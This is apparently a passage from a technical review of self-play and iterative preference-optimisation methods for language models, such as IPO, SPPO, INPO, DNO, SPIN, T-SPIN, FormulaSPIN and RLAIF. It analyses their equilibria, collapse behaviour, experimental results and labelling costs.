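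Chen and colleagues recommend a larger τ, less on-policy sampling and a reference that stays closer to the original. The advice about the reference holds when τ is fixed, but the final policy depends on τ(1 − α). In the example, α = 0 with τ = 0.1 and α = 0.7 with τ = 0.33 both give an effective penalty of about 0.1. Training oscillates with the first pair of settings, but the equilibrium is stable with the second because each round moves the policy less. Online IPO takes only one small gradient step before sampling again, so it can also reach an equilibrium that complete rounds of training would overshoot. In this three-response game, small enough steps spiral inwards at any positive τ.

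### When one response takes over

Without cycles, repeated training has a different risk. Suppose raters prefer A to B 80% of the time and these are the only responses. Whatever the sampling distribution, A's average win rate is 0.3 higher than B's, so each round adds 0.3/τ to A's log-odds. The table shows how often the policy gives A when τ = 1 and the reference is uniform:

| α | 1 round | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | Limit |
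|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 88% | 93% | 95% |
| 1 | 57% | 95% | 99.8% | 100% |

With a fixed reference, each round repeats the same modest change, but when the reference is updated along with the model, the changes accumulate and the policy's entropy falls towards zero. This collapse happens even though the preferences stay fixed and every label reflects them accurately, so it is separate from the collapse caused by a model supplying its own labels.

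For strongly transitive preferences in which neighbouring responses differ against at least one opponent, Chen and colleagues prove that α = 1 leads to complete collapse onto the best response at any τ, provided some sampling comes from the fixed distribution. When α is below 1, every response keeps some probability, but the best one can still take nearly all of it. With a uniform reference, its share eventually stays above

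1 − 1 / (exp(λδ / (2τ(1 − α))) − 1).

Here δ is (1 − λ) times the smallest gap between neighbouring responses' average win rates against the fixed sampling distribution. The bound shows that collapse becomes severe as τ(1 − α) shrinks, but it is loose. In the example with α = 0.9 and half the sampling on-policy, the bound is below zero, while A's actual share approaches 95%. The bound's dependence on λ can also mislead. It gives no useful limit when sampling is entirely on-policy or entirely off-policy, yet A's share in the example is the same in both cases.

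Chen and colleagues argue that a more diverse reference policy can't prevent this in the long run because repeated rounds dilute its influence, but that happens only at α = 1, where the original reference drops out of the update. For any smaller α, π_ref stays at full strength in the formula for the final policy regardless of the number of rounds, although strong preferences can outweigh it.

### A simulation with human scores

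To see whether these patterns appear outside constructed examples, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which people scored 35,331 responses on several qualities. They took sets of four responses to the same prompt. For each pair in a set, they picked one quality at random and passed the difference in scores through a sigmoid to get a win probability. Because different pairs could use different qualities, the preferences could form cycles. This produced 118 cyclic preference matrices and 4,924 strongly transitive ones.

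They ran 3,000 rounds on each matrix from a uniform starting policy. On the cyclic matrices, average oscillation grew as α or λ/τ increased, although its strength varied widely between matrices. On the strongly transitive matrices, raising either setting drove the average entropy close to zero. In one case they examined closely, the policy with α = 0.95 put essentially all its probability on the best response.

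The human scores make the preferences more realistic than those in Rock, Paper, Scissors, but the cycles partly reflect the random choice of qualities, and the win probabilities came from the sigmoid. The simulation also didn't train a language model. Each policy was a list of four probabilities, which the exact formula updated in every round. A real model shares its weights across prompts and takes a limited number of gradient steps on a sample of responses, and few developers would retrain it 3,000 times.

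## Do self-play methods that use a preference judge need fewer labels?

Online IPO needs a label from a judge at every training step. Three methods from 2024 work in a few large rounds instead. In each round, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge compares them, and training on the verdicts produces the model for the next round. Nobody has to label the new responses by hand, but all three methods still need a judge, whose standards come from earlier labels or a stronger model.

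### A policy that nothing beats

Zeng and colleagues note that scores can't represent circular preferences. A group can have such preferences even when each member is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. If a policy always gives the same response, most raters would prefer a different one.

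A policy that mixes responses can avoid this. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. A policy could give A two times in seven, B once and C four times. Against this policy, A wins 90% of the time when it meets B, 40% when it meets C and 50% when it meets A, which averages 50% when weighted by how often the policy gives each response. B and C also average 50%. Every other policy is a mixture of the three, so none can beat this one more than half the time.

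Such a policy exists for any finite set of responses, whatever the preferences are. By the minimax theorem of game theory, when two players' chances of winning add up to one, the best win rates they can guarantee also add up to one. Both players here have the same options, so each can guarantee a win rate of one half.

The unbeaten policy can favour a different response than IPO does. If opponents are equally common, the average win rates in the example are 0.60 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.47 for C, so IPO with a uniform reference policy promotes A most. The unbeaten policy gives C most often, because C beats A. When a majority prefers one response to every other, the unbeaten policy always gives that response instead of mixing several. A KL penalty weakens the guarantee of being unbeaten, because the policy gives up some wins to stay close to the reference.

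### Approaching it in rounds

Let a(y) be the probability that y beats a response from the current policy, π_t. A simple way to approach the unbeaten policy is to multiply each response's probability by a factor that grows with a(y):

π_next(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(a(y)/τ).

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, use this update. Their method, SPPO, fits it with a squared loss on single responses:

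[log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − (a(y) − ½)/τ]².

At τ = 1, SPPO's target for a response that wins 70% of its comparisons is a 22% increase in probability, and its target for one that wins half is no change. DPO and IPO cancel the normalising term log Z by subtracting one response's equation from another's. SPPO instead replaces log Z with the constant 1/(2τ), which is accurate when τ is large. When τ is small, the targets may be impossible to reach. For example, if two responses are equally likely and one always beats the other, τ = 0.1 would require the winner's probability to rise twelvefold from 50%.

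SPPO sets a separate target for each response, positive for a winning response and negative for a losing one, whereas the IPO loss depends only on the margin between two responses.

Wu and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches the unbeaten policy if the updates are small enough. The last policy may not approach it. SPPO uses the latest model as the next reference policy, which corresponds to α = 1 in the analysis by Chen and colleagues. In that case, the equilibrium of Rock, Paper, Scissors is unstable at any τ.

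Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, keep a pull towards the original reference policy. The update in their method, INPO, is

π_next(y) ∝ π_t(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α) · exp(a(y)/κ), with α = 1 − τ/κ.

Here τ is the penalty in the game itself, and κ (kappa) controls the size of each step, with a larger κ giving smaller steps. Smaller steps help keep the policy from jumping between responses. If the rounds settle, they settle at the equilibrium for τ, whatever the value of κ.

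The loss is a close relative of IPO's:

(h_t − 1/(2κ))².

The margin h_t is IPO's log-ratio margin with the mixture π_t^α · π_ref^(1−α) in place of the reference policy. If κ = τ, the mixture is π_ref, and INPO minimises the ordinary IPO loss on pairs from the current policy. As in IPO, one label per pair can replace the unknown average win rates, provided both responses are drawn independently from the current policy.

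Zhang and colleagues also prove that the last policy converges and that its error falls in proportion to one over the number of rounds. The proof assumes that κ grows on a fixed schedule and that each round reaches its exact optimum. After three rounds at τ = 0.1, their bound on the KL divergence from the equilibrium is at least 640, which is so loose that it barely constrains the policy.

Rosset and colleagues' Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), also from 2024, has the same target policy as SPPO but fits it on pairs. Its loss is a cross-entropy, like DPO's, but the target is σ(a(y) − a(y′)) instead of a label of 0 or 1. The average win rates a(y) and a(y′) differ by at most 1, so the target never exceeds about 0.73. The practical version of DNO is much closer to ordinary DPO.

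### What the 2024 experiments measured

Wu and colleagues used SPPO to train Mistral 7B Instruct on 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, without its responses or labels. Their judge was PairRM, a pretrained preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2, the trained model reached a length-corrected win rate of 28.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, and a run from Llama 3 8B Instruct reached 38.8%. Both improved on their starting models by more than 11 points. Wu and colleagues report that repeated DPO and IPO training with the same judge tended to lower scores on other benchmarks, while SPPO improved them.

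INPO ran for three rounds with new prompts in each, starting from a version of Llama 3 8B trained on demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues tried two judges. One was a Bradley-Terry reward model, and the other was a preference model that reads two responses together. These were the length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2:

| | Reward model as judge | Preference model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 16.0% | 16.0% |
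| Repeated DPO | 28.3% | 28.5% |
| SPPO | – | 32.8% |
| INPO | 37.6% | 42.6% |

INPO gained 21.6 points with a judge that assumes Bradley-Terry and 26.6 with one that doesn't, so most of the improvement didn't depend on dropping that assumption. The extra five points may instead come from the second judge being more accurate, since it also agrees with reference labels more often on a benchmark for judges. INPO's 14-point lead over repeated DPO with the same judge is harder to explain. DPO and IPO score almost the same offline when researchers tune both, so some of this lead may come from differences in tuning.

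The experiment also departs from INPO's derivation. For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues sampled eight responses from the model and used the preference model to run a knockout tournament among them. They trained on the best and worst responses, which are not independent samples, so the proof doesn't cover them. If preferences were circular, the winner would also depend on how the responses were matched in the tournament.

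Scores in the 40s were impressive for an 8-billion-parameter model in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus scored 40.5%. They are now mainly of historical interest, and GPT-4 Turbo is a weak opponent by current standards. AlpacaEval 2 is also easy to exploit. A later study scored 86.5% by giving the same adversarially written response to every prompt.

### Direct Nash Optimization in practice

DNO's practical version takes responses from the model in training and adds one from a stronger model, the teacher. A judge scores every response. The model then trains on pairs whose scores differ enough, using the ordinary DPO loss with the current model as the reference policy. Later rounds reuse some earlier pairs. In their largest run, Rosset and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as both teacher and judge. After six rounds, their 7-billion-parameter model had a length-corrected win rate of 33% against GPT-4 Turbo.

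In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the practical version from its published description. They ran their experiments in 2024 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, dividing UltraFeedback's 63,967 prompts among three rounds. For each prompt, the model generated five responses and GPT-4o generated a sixth, then GPT-4o scored all six together from 0 to 6. A response could be the preferred one in a pair if it scored at least 5 and the other scored at least two points lower. The gap could be one point when the model's own response beat GPT-4o's, to allow for GPT-4o's tendency to favour its own responses.

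The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4o, with GPT-4o again as the judge:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7% | 6.8% |
| Fine-tuning on highly rated responses | 33.7% | 5.4% |
| Offline DPO | 37.0% | 7.1% |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 9.9% |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6% | 13.6% |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 18.4% |
| Larger model of the same family | 41.4% | 23.1% |

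Offline DPO used UltraFeedback's older responses and ratings, so it differs from DNO in its data as well as in having no new rounds. Tsai and colleagues note that they didn't run the most informative control, which would train offline DPO on the pairs from DNO's first round. Without it, we can't tell how much the later rounds of fresh responses add. Their own runs of SPPO and online DPO on Llama finished slightly below the starting model, but they tuned only the learning rate and draw no conclusion about either method.

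The teacher's answers seem to matter a good deal. In a separate set of runs, full DNO reached a length-corrected win rate of 43.9%. Removing GPT-4o's answers lowered this to 37.0%, which cut the gain over the starting model from 12.2 points to 5.3, but the raw win rate hardly changed. Removing the pairs from earlier rounds lowered the score by about 10 points compared with a matching run.

None of these results measure a benefit from general preferences, the feature that motivates the game. Tsai and colleagues say they didn't test circular preferences, and their procedure couldn't have learned from them, so the higher scores must have another cause. GPT-4o gives each response to a prompt one number, and the response with the higher number always wins, so the resulting pairs can't form a cycle. The DPO loss then fits the pairs with a Bradley-Terry model, which can't represent cycles either.

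Some of the gain may also reflect GPT-4o's preferences, because it wrote the teacher's answers, scored the candidates, judged the evaluation and served as the opponent. Each configuration ran only once. Replacing GPT-4o as the training judge with a larger open model from the same family preserved 62% of Llama's gain and 82% of Mistral's. Responses also grew longer, from about 1,400 to 7,500 characters on average for Mistral, even though the scoring instructions reserved the top mark for concise answers.

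### Counting the labels

None of these methods returns to a person for labels once training begins. The verdicts still number in the hundreds of thousands.

SPPO estimates a response's win rate by comparing it with the other responses to the same prompt, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses. Five responses make ten pairs, or 600,000 comparisons over 60,000 prompts if every pair is compared once. INPO's tournament needs 11 comparisons for eight responses, whereas comparing every pair would take 28. DNO needs one score per response, or about 384,000 scores in the study by Tsai and colleagues. They counted about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, roughly half to write answers and half to score them.

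Many of these verdicts may be unnecessary. Tsai and colleagues sampled one response per prompt from the model instead of five, so GPT-4o had two candidates to score for each prompt instead of six. This cut the number of training pairs from 68,524 to 6,733, and the win rate was slightly higher, at 44.9% against 43.9%. In another set of runs, they raised the required gap in scores from one point to five. This cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, and the win rate was again slightly higher, at 38.1% against 36.6%. The second change saves training time but no judging, because GPT-4o must still score all the candidates to find the pairs with a wide gap.

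Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, give a theoretical reason why the label count could also rise. They show that the standard iterative approach can perform exponentially worse as the KL penalty weakens, because it explores too little. A judge can only reward responses the model writes, so a good response that the model almost never writes may go undiscovered for many rounds. To address this, they deliberately search for informative responses.

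The judge also needs labels for its own training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a good reward model needs a large amount of human-labelled data, and SPPO's 60,000 prompts don't include PairRM's training data. Reusing a judge can make up for the labels needed to train it, as it did in the online IPO experiment. But the extra labels the judge produces contain no new information about what people want, and only further human checks would show whether it remains reliable as the model's responses change.

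A method described as "self-play" may still get its labels from an outside model. *Jais 2* (Jais Team, 2026) describes Arabic-centred models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on more than 200,000 preference pairs. The team began with public preference collections, rewrote the prompts and had their own model answer them, a step they call self-play. An unnamed frontier model then criticised each answer and supplied a preferred response, acting as both judge and teacher, as GPT-4o did in the DNO study. The team trained on the pairs with DPO, not with a method that seeks an equilibrium, and report that this improved instruction following in Arabic and English.

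## Can human-written answers replace preference labels?

In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) proposed SPIN, a form of self-play that needs no preference judge. SPIN reuses the demonstrations from fine-tuning and has the model answer the same prompts. It always treats the demonstration as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Nobody compares the two, so the method depends on the demonstrations being better than the model's answers.

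### The loss as a two-player game

SPIN trains in rounds. Each prompt comes with a demonstration y, and at the start of each round the current policy π_t writes its own response y′. Chen and colleagues derive the loss from a two-player game.

The first player chooses a function f that scores responses. Its aim is to give demonstrations higher scores than the model's responses. Simply maximising the average of f(y) − f(y′) would reward ever more extreme scores, so the player instead minimises the average of

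−log σ(f(y) − f(y′)).

This is the loss for fitting a reward model in RLHF, with the demonstration as the winner.

The second player chooses the next policy, π. Its aim is to write responses that f scores highly without moving far from the current policy, so it maximises

average of f − τ · KL(π ‖ π_t).

As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy has an exact formula, π(y) = π_t(y) · exp(f(y)/τ) / Z.

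The two problems become one if the first player may use only functions of the form f(y) = τ · log(π(y)/π_t(y)), where π is a policy that the language model can represent. Putting such an f into the formula gives back π itself, with Z = 1. The policy that defines the best scoring function is therefore also the second player's best policy, and training one network solves both problems. The first player's loss becomes

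L_SPIN = −log σ(τh_t),

where h_t is the log-ratio margin of the demonstration over the model's response, with π_t as the reference policy. This is the DPO loss with a new reference policy in each round.

### One round on one prompt

One prompt in the SPIN paper is a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration includes a disclaimer about lacking current data and names buses as historically the most popular choice. The starting model answered that 55% of commuters use cars, 23% public transport, 12% bikes and 10% walk, figures that Chen and colleagues suspect are invented. SPIN treats the demonstration as the preferred answer.

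Suppose training raises the demonstration's log-probability by 4 and lowers that of the answer with percentages by 6. The margin then grows from 0 to 10, and at τ = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. After one round, the new model's answer began with a similar disclaimer and listed buses, trains and ferries without percentages. Answers like this become the rejected responses in the next round, and the new model becomes the reference policy.

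SPIN would have rejected the first answer even if its figures had been correct. The model may also copy the form of a demonstration without its caution. On a question about economic growth in the town of Horsham, the demonstration gave a disclaimer and no figures. After three rounds, the model's answer opened with a similar disclaimer but then quoted growth forecasts, which it attributed to a 2019 PwC report.

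### Why training stops

Suppose the model's responses to a prompt follow the same distribution as the demonstrations. Then for any two texts A and B, A is as likely to be the demonstration and B the model's response as the reverse. The margin is h in one case and −h in the other. The average of −log σ(τh) and −log σ(−τh) is lowest at h = 0, so no change to the policy can reduce the loss.

Training with the IPO loss would also stop there, because the average of (h − 1/(2τ))² and (−h − 1/(2τ))² is h² plus a constant, which is smallest at h = 0. A developer could therefore use IPO's loss on SPIN's pairs. However, IPO's link to average win rates requires both responses to come from the same distribution, and SPIN's pairs meet that condition only once training has finished.

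When the distributions differ, the loss in effect gives each response a reward of log(π_demo(y)/π_t(y)), where π_demo is the distribution of demonstrations. The reward is positive for responses that demonstrators write more often than the model does. The exact optimum of a round is

π_next(y) ∝ π_t(y) · (π_demo(y)/π_t(y))^(1/τ).

Suppose there are two possible answers, and demonstrators give the first 60% of the time while the model gives it 50%. With τ = 1, one round takes the model to 60%. With τ = 5, it reaches only 52%. With τ = 0.1, it overshoots to 98%, and the next round takes it to almost 0%. Each exact round multiplies the gap between the model's log-odds and the demonstrators' by 1 − 1/τ, so the rounds converge only if τ is above one half.

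Chen and colleagues used τ = 0.1 in their first three rounds and τ = 5 in the last. Their theorem shows that a model that already matches the demonstrators' distribution will stay there, but not that training at τ = 0.1 would reach it. The runs probably stayed stable because two passes through the data at a low learning rate left each round far from its optimum. A dataset with one demonstration per prompt also makes every label one-sided, so the margin can grow without limit, as in ordinary DPO.

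### The original results

Chen and colleagues started from a version of Mistral 7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on UltraChat200k, a collection of about 200,000 dialogues. They took 50,000 prompts with their demonstrations and ran four rounds. From the second round on, they added the previous round's pairs to the new ones. The average in the table covers six benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

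| | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.1 | 26.8 | 43.7 |
| One more pass of ordinary fine-tuning | 57.2 | 25.9 | 44.4 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.8 | 35.1 | 49.2 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.1 | 35.8 | 55.2 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.2 | 39.0 | 54.9 |
| DPO on GPT-4 labels | 61.3 | 33.4 | 55.2 |
| SPIN, round 4, then DPO | 64.1 | 38.0 | 60.1 |

SPIN improved the model using these demonstrations even though further ordinary fine-tuning on them no longer helped. Starting a second round with fresh responses improved the model more than training for longer within the first round.

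The DPO model had the same starting point and learned from about 62,000 preference pairs judged by GPT-4. SPIN overtook it in the second round. However, these benchmarks mainly test knowledge and reasoning, whereas developers often use preference labels to improve open-ended answers. Adding DPO after SPIN raised the average by another 0.9 points, so the model learned something from the labels that it had not learned from SPIN.

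Chen and colleagues describe their demonstrations as human-annotated, but the demonstrations came from UltraChat, whose dialogues OpenAI's Turbo models generated. The experiment therefore compared training on one OpenAI model's answers with training on another's preference labels. It shows that demonstrations can provide much of the benefit of preference labels, but not that human-written answers can replace AI-generated labels.

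### When the model catches up with the demonstrations

If the model writes text identical to the demonstration, the margin is 0 under every policy and the model learns nothing from the pair. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* that SPIN becomes unstable as the model's responses grow more similar to the demonstrations, because the loss no longer favours any particular policy. In their own run of SPIN on the same starting model, the average over ten benchmarks peaked at 41.1 in the third round and fell to 40.6 by the fifth.

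Their method, T-SPIN, adds a third response, y₀, which the model wrote before any self-play. With their default settings, the loss is

−log σ(s(y) − s(y′)) − 0.1 · log σ(s(y′) − s(y₀)), where s(y) = log π(y).

The second term favours the latest model's response, y′, over the starting model's, y₀. It still provides a signal when y′ is indistinguishable from y, because y₀ stays fixed. Nobody checks that y′ is better than y₀, so this label rests on the assumption that earlier rounds improved the model. In the first round, both responses come from the starting model and the second term has no weight.

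T-SPIN also drops the reference policy from the loss. Under SPIN, as under DPO, the preferred response can have the higher log-ratio but the lower probability, and Wang and colleagues found this in nearly half of their samples. T-SPIN scores each response by its log-probability alone. The derivation replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. The starting model then affects the loss only through the responses it generated.

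With 50,000 demonstrations, T-SPIN reached an average score of 42.6 in its second round and 43.5 in its fifth. Without the third response, it reached only 41.8 after five rounds. Supervised fine-tuning on all 200,000 demonstrations scored 42.0, which is the basis for the claim that T-SPIN can match it with 25% of the annotated data.

That claim leaves out the starting model's earlier training. Chen and colleagues report that Hugging Face had already fine-tuned it on UltraChat200k, so it had learned from the full collection before T-SPIN began. T-SPIN's lead in the second round also comes entirely from IFEval, a test of instruction following, where it scored 27.0 and ordinary fine-tuning scored 19.3. On the other nine benchmarks, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 44.5 and T-SPIN 44.3. In the fairest comparison, both methods used the same 50,000 demonstrations, and T-SPIN led 42.6 to 40.7. This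 is good evidence that T-SPIN gets more from a given set of demonstrations, but not that a developer could have started with a quarter of the collection.

### Imitation and its ceiling

In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe SPIN as a form of adversarial imitation learning, an approach that has been used in robotics. One player looks for a reward that separates the behaviour of an expert (in SPIN, the demonstrator) from that of a learner, and the other changes the learner's behaviour to earn more of that reward.

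A link function determines how the difference in reward between expert and learner enters the objective, and therefore which measure of distance training reduces:

- With the identity link and rewards between −R and R, the best reward is R wherever the demonstrator is more likely than the policy to give a response, and −R wherever it is less likely. The objective becomes 2R times the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For the policies that give an answer 60% and 50% of the time, this distance is 0.1.
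- With the logistic link, which SPIN uses in practice, repeated rounds reduce KL(π_demo ‖ π). Each exact round leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/τ of the previous divergence. The proof requires τ to be at least 1, so it covers only the last of Chen and colleagues' four rounds.

The identity link differs from the identity function in IPO because it acts on a difference in reward rather than on a probability of winning.

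Both distances reach zero only when the policy matches the demonstrator, so if the rounds converge, the model can't keep improving beyond the source of its demonstrations. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge this limit. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the same KL divergence, so with unlimited demonstrations and a fully flexible model, it would end at the same policy as SPIN. Any advantage of SPIN must come from how it uses limited data. Both methods make the demonstrations more likely, but SPIN also makes the model's current responses less likely.

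Li and colleagues designed their own algorithm, SPIF, to limit the size of the rewards. For a demonstration y and a response y′, its main loss is

½ [τ · log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − ½]² + ½ [τ · log(π(y′)/π_t(y′)) + ½]².

Another term penalises large changes in log-probability. The main loss corresponds to a chi-squared divergence between the demonstrator and an equal mixture of demonstrator and policy. This divergence measures squared differences in probability. Like SPPO, SPIF gives each response its own finite target, but it only requires knowing which response is the demonstration, not how often a judge prefers each response.

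They compared the methods on 50,000 UltraChat examples, with five random seeds. These are the average scores on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, with three rounds for SPIN and SPIF:

| | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | SPIN | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |

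SPIN finished within 0.2 points of supervised fine-tuning on all three models, so its large gains from 2024 did not appear in this comparison. SPIF did better, but its lead over supervised fine-tuning was only 0.7 points on the 14B model, possibly because UltraChat dates from 2023 and the strongest of the three models had less to learn from it. In a longer run on Qwen3 4B, SPIF's scores levelled off after the third of six rounds, as expected if the demonstrations limit performance.

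### When more than one answer is right

SPIN rejects every response that differs from the demonstration, even if both are correct. *Formula SPIN* (Xie, 2026) shows how this can damage training on spreadsheet formulas. Suppose the demonstration is SUM(A1:A5) and the model writes A1+A2+A3+A4+A5. SPIN makes the model's formula less likely, although it gives the same result. In another example, the long form may be the demonstration and SUM the model's answer, so training pushes the other way. About 15% to 20% of the model's formulas were correct but differed from the demonstration.

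Xie's method, FormulaSPIN, runs both formulas on the table and weights the pair according to the results:

- If the model's formula is identical to the demonstration or fails to run, the weight is 0.
- If it gives a different result, the weight is 1.
- If it gives the same result in a different form, the weight is at most 0.25. The exact value is 0.25 times the share of such formulas among all those that run and differ from the demonstration.

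The small weight in the last case nudges the model towards the demonstrations' style, which is usually more concise. Formulas that fail to run get no weight because their errors vary too much to give a consistent signal.

Xie trained Llama 3.1 8B on a benchmark of 70,799 requests with matching formulas. The table shows how often each model wrote the same formula as the reference in the test set, and how often its formula gave the same result:

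| | Same formula | Same result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.2% | 81.1% |
| Plain SPIN, round 4 | 70.6% | 82.4% |
| DPO with GPT-4.1 labels | 72.2% | 84.5% |
| FormulaSPIN, round 2 | 72.5% | 84.7% |
| FormulaSPIN, round 4 | 74.9% | 87.1% |

Plain SPIN peaked at 71.9% for identical formulas in its second round. When FormulaSPIN ignored correct alternatives completely, it scored 86.9% for correct results, almost the same as with the small weight. Most of the improvement in correctness therefore seems to come from no longer penalising formulas that work.

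The benefit of adjusting the small weight is less certain. Going by Xie's counts of the training formulas, the weight rose only from about 0.13 to 0.14 over the four rounds. Yet a run with a fixed weight of 0.10 matched the reference formula 2.6 points less often. Such a small difference in weight seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The comparison with DPO is also less direct than it looks, because the DPO pairs already used execution to pick the winner when the results differed. GPT-4.1 chose only between formulas with the same result. FormulaSPIN had the further advantage of fresh responses in every round, and it was about level with DPO after two rounds. The experiment does show that a developer can drop GPT-4.1's verdicts on this task without losing accuracy.

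The method still needs the reference formulas. A spreadsheet program can check whether a formula runs, but not whether it answers the user's question. Running it on one table may also fail to reveal an error. For example, SUM(A1:A4) and SUM(A1:A5) give the same result if A5 is empty. The references are not always the best answers. Xie inspected 500 of them and judged that 18.3% could be more concise or idiomatic.

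### The price of a demonstration

SPIN and its successors replace preference labels with demonstrations, which people or stronger models must write. This takes the least extra work when a developer already has demonstrations, as most do after supervised fine-tuning. Developers can reuse each demonstration in every round, pairing it with a newer response from the model. In the original experiment, 50,000 demonstrations produced 200,000 new pairs over four rounds. The process took about 36 additional hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, about 30 of them for training.

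If people must write new demonstrations, preference labels will often be cheaper, since choosing between two answers usually takes less time than writing a good one. People can also recognise an answer better than any they could have written. A preference label can reward such an answer, whereas SPIN would train the model to favour the demonstration over it. Using a stronger model to write the demonstrations saves human time, but training then aims for the quality of that model's answers and cannot go beyond it.

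For specialised work, human-written answers may be cheaper than preference labels when records already exist. A company with thousands of working spreadsheets already has reference formulas, and running them to check a model's answers costs far less than hiring experts to compare alternatives. Essays and advice can't be tested this way, so a method that treats every departure from the demonstration as a mistake will also reject good alternatives.

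Human-written answers also become a worse substitute for preference labels as the model improves. Li and colleagues point out that for some prompts, the demonstration may be no better than the model's response, or even partly worse. The automatic label is then uninformative or wrong, and this happens more often with a better model. A developer could use SPIN while the demonstrations are clearly better, then pay for preference labels on the prompts where they no longer are.

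## Can a model label its own responses?

A model can label its own responses well enough to improve on some tests. However, it usually learned to judge from earlier human or AI data, so self-labelling often still depends on old judgements. The same is true when a different model supplies the labels, an approach researchers tried first.

### Labels from another model

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI labels on the same preference pairs (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, then used each to train a policy, starting from the smallest PaLM 2 model.

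The judge received instructions and two numbered responses. Its label was the probability that it would write "1" rather than "2" as its answer. Language models can favour a response because of its position, so the researchers ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. People then evaluated the trained policies:

| | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
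| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

The starting model's replies were harmless 64% of the time. People preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies, so neither source of labels had a clear advantage. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Training on both kinds together did no better than training on human labels alone.

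The AI labels still depended on some human ones. For each task, Lee and colleagues tested several prompts for the judge on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs with human labels, then used the prompt that produced labels matching the human ones most often.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human-labelled and synthetic preference pairs at equal cost. They estimated that a human-labelled pair cost $1.30, based on crowdworker costs in an earlier project. A synthetic pair cost about $0.01 for helpfulness and $0.02 for summaries, including generating the responses. Almost all of this was for judging, because the judge voted 32 times on each pair. For helpfulness, $1,000 would buy 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

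They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, first on the preferred responses and then with DPO. On helpfulness, synthetic data did at least as well as every human dataset at each budget up to $1,000, but its benefits levelled off after a few hundred dollars. With $13,000 of human data, or 10,000 pairs, two of the three models beat their best results from synthetic data on helpfulness, but none did on summaries.

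This comparison tests whole datasets rather than labels alone, because the synthetic and human datasets contained different responses. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic responses, and Qwen3 32B labelled them. The human datasets varied in quality. In one, preferences were inferred from the scores of Reddit comments, and training on it left all three models below their untrained baselines. A language model judged the responses to produce the final win rates. On 50 comparisons per task, it agreed with each of two human annotators 66% to 78% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

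Predicting one person's preferences is harder than predicting those of a typical rater. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gave a language model some of a buyer's choices between descriptions and had it predict the rest. The model was right 61.6% of the time, which the paper describes as too low to replace human evaluation.

### A judge no stronger than the policy

When a large model labels responses for a small one, the small model may improve only because it is learning from a better model. Lee and colleagues tested this by replacing the large labeller, PaLM 2 Large, with a model the same size as the one being trained. People preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the larger model did the labelling.

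In another test, on helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model. During training, the judge scored each response from 1 to 10 by averaging the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability it gave each. People preferred the trained model's replies 66% of the time, so the model had improved using only its own scores.

Google had already tuned this model to follow instructions but had not trained it with reinforcement learning, so a judge doesn't always need earlier reinforcement learning on preferences. Instruction tuning still requires many examples of good answers, which people or other models must supply.

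### Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model judge its own responses over repeated rounds of training. They argued that human ability may limit a reward model trained on human preferences, and that a frozen reward model can't improve along with the policy. In their method, one model writes several responses to each prompt and scores them. Responses with different scores form preference pairs, and training on these pairs with DPO produces the model for the next round.

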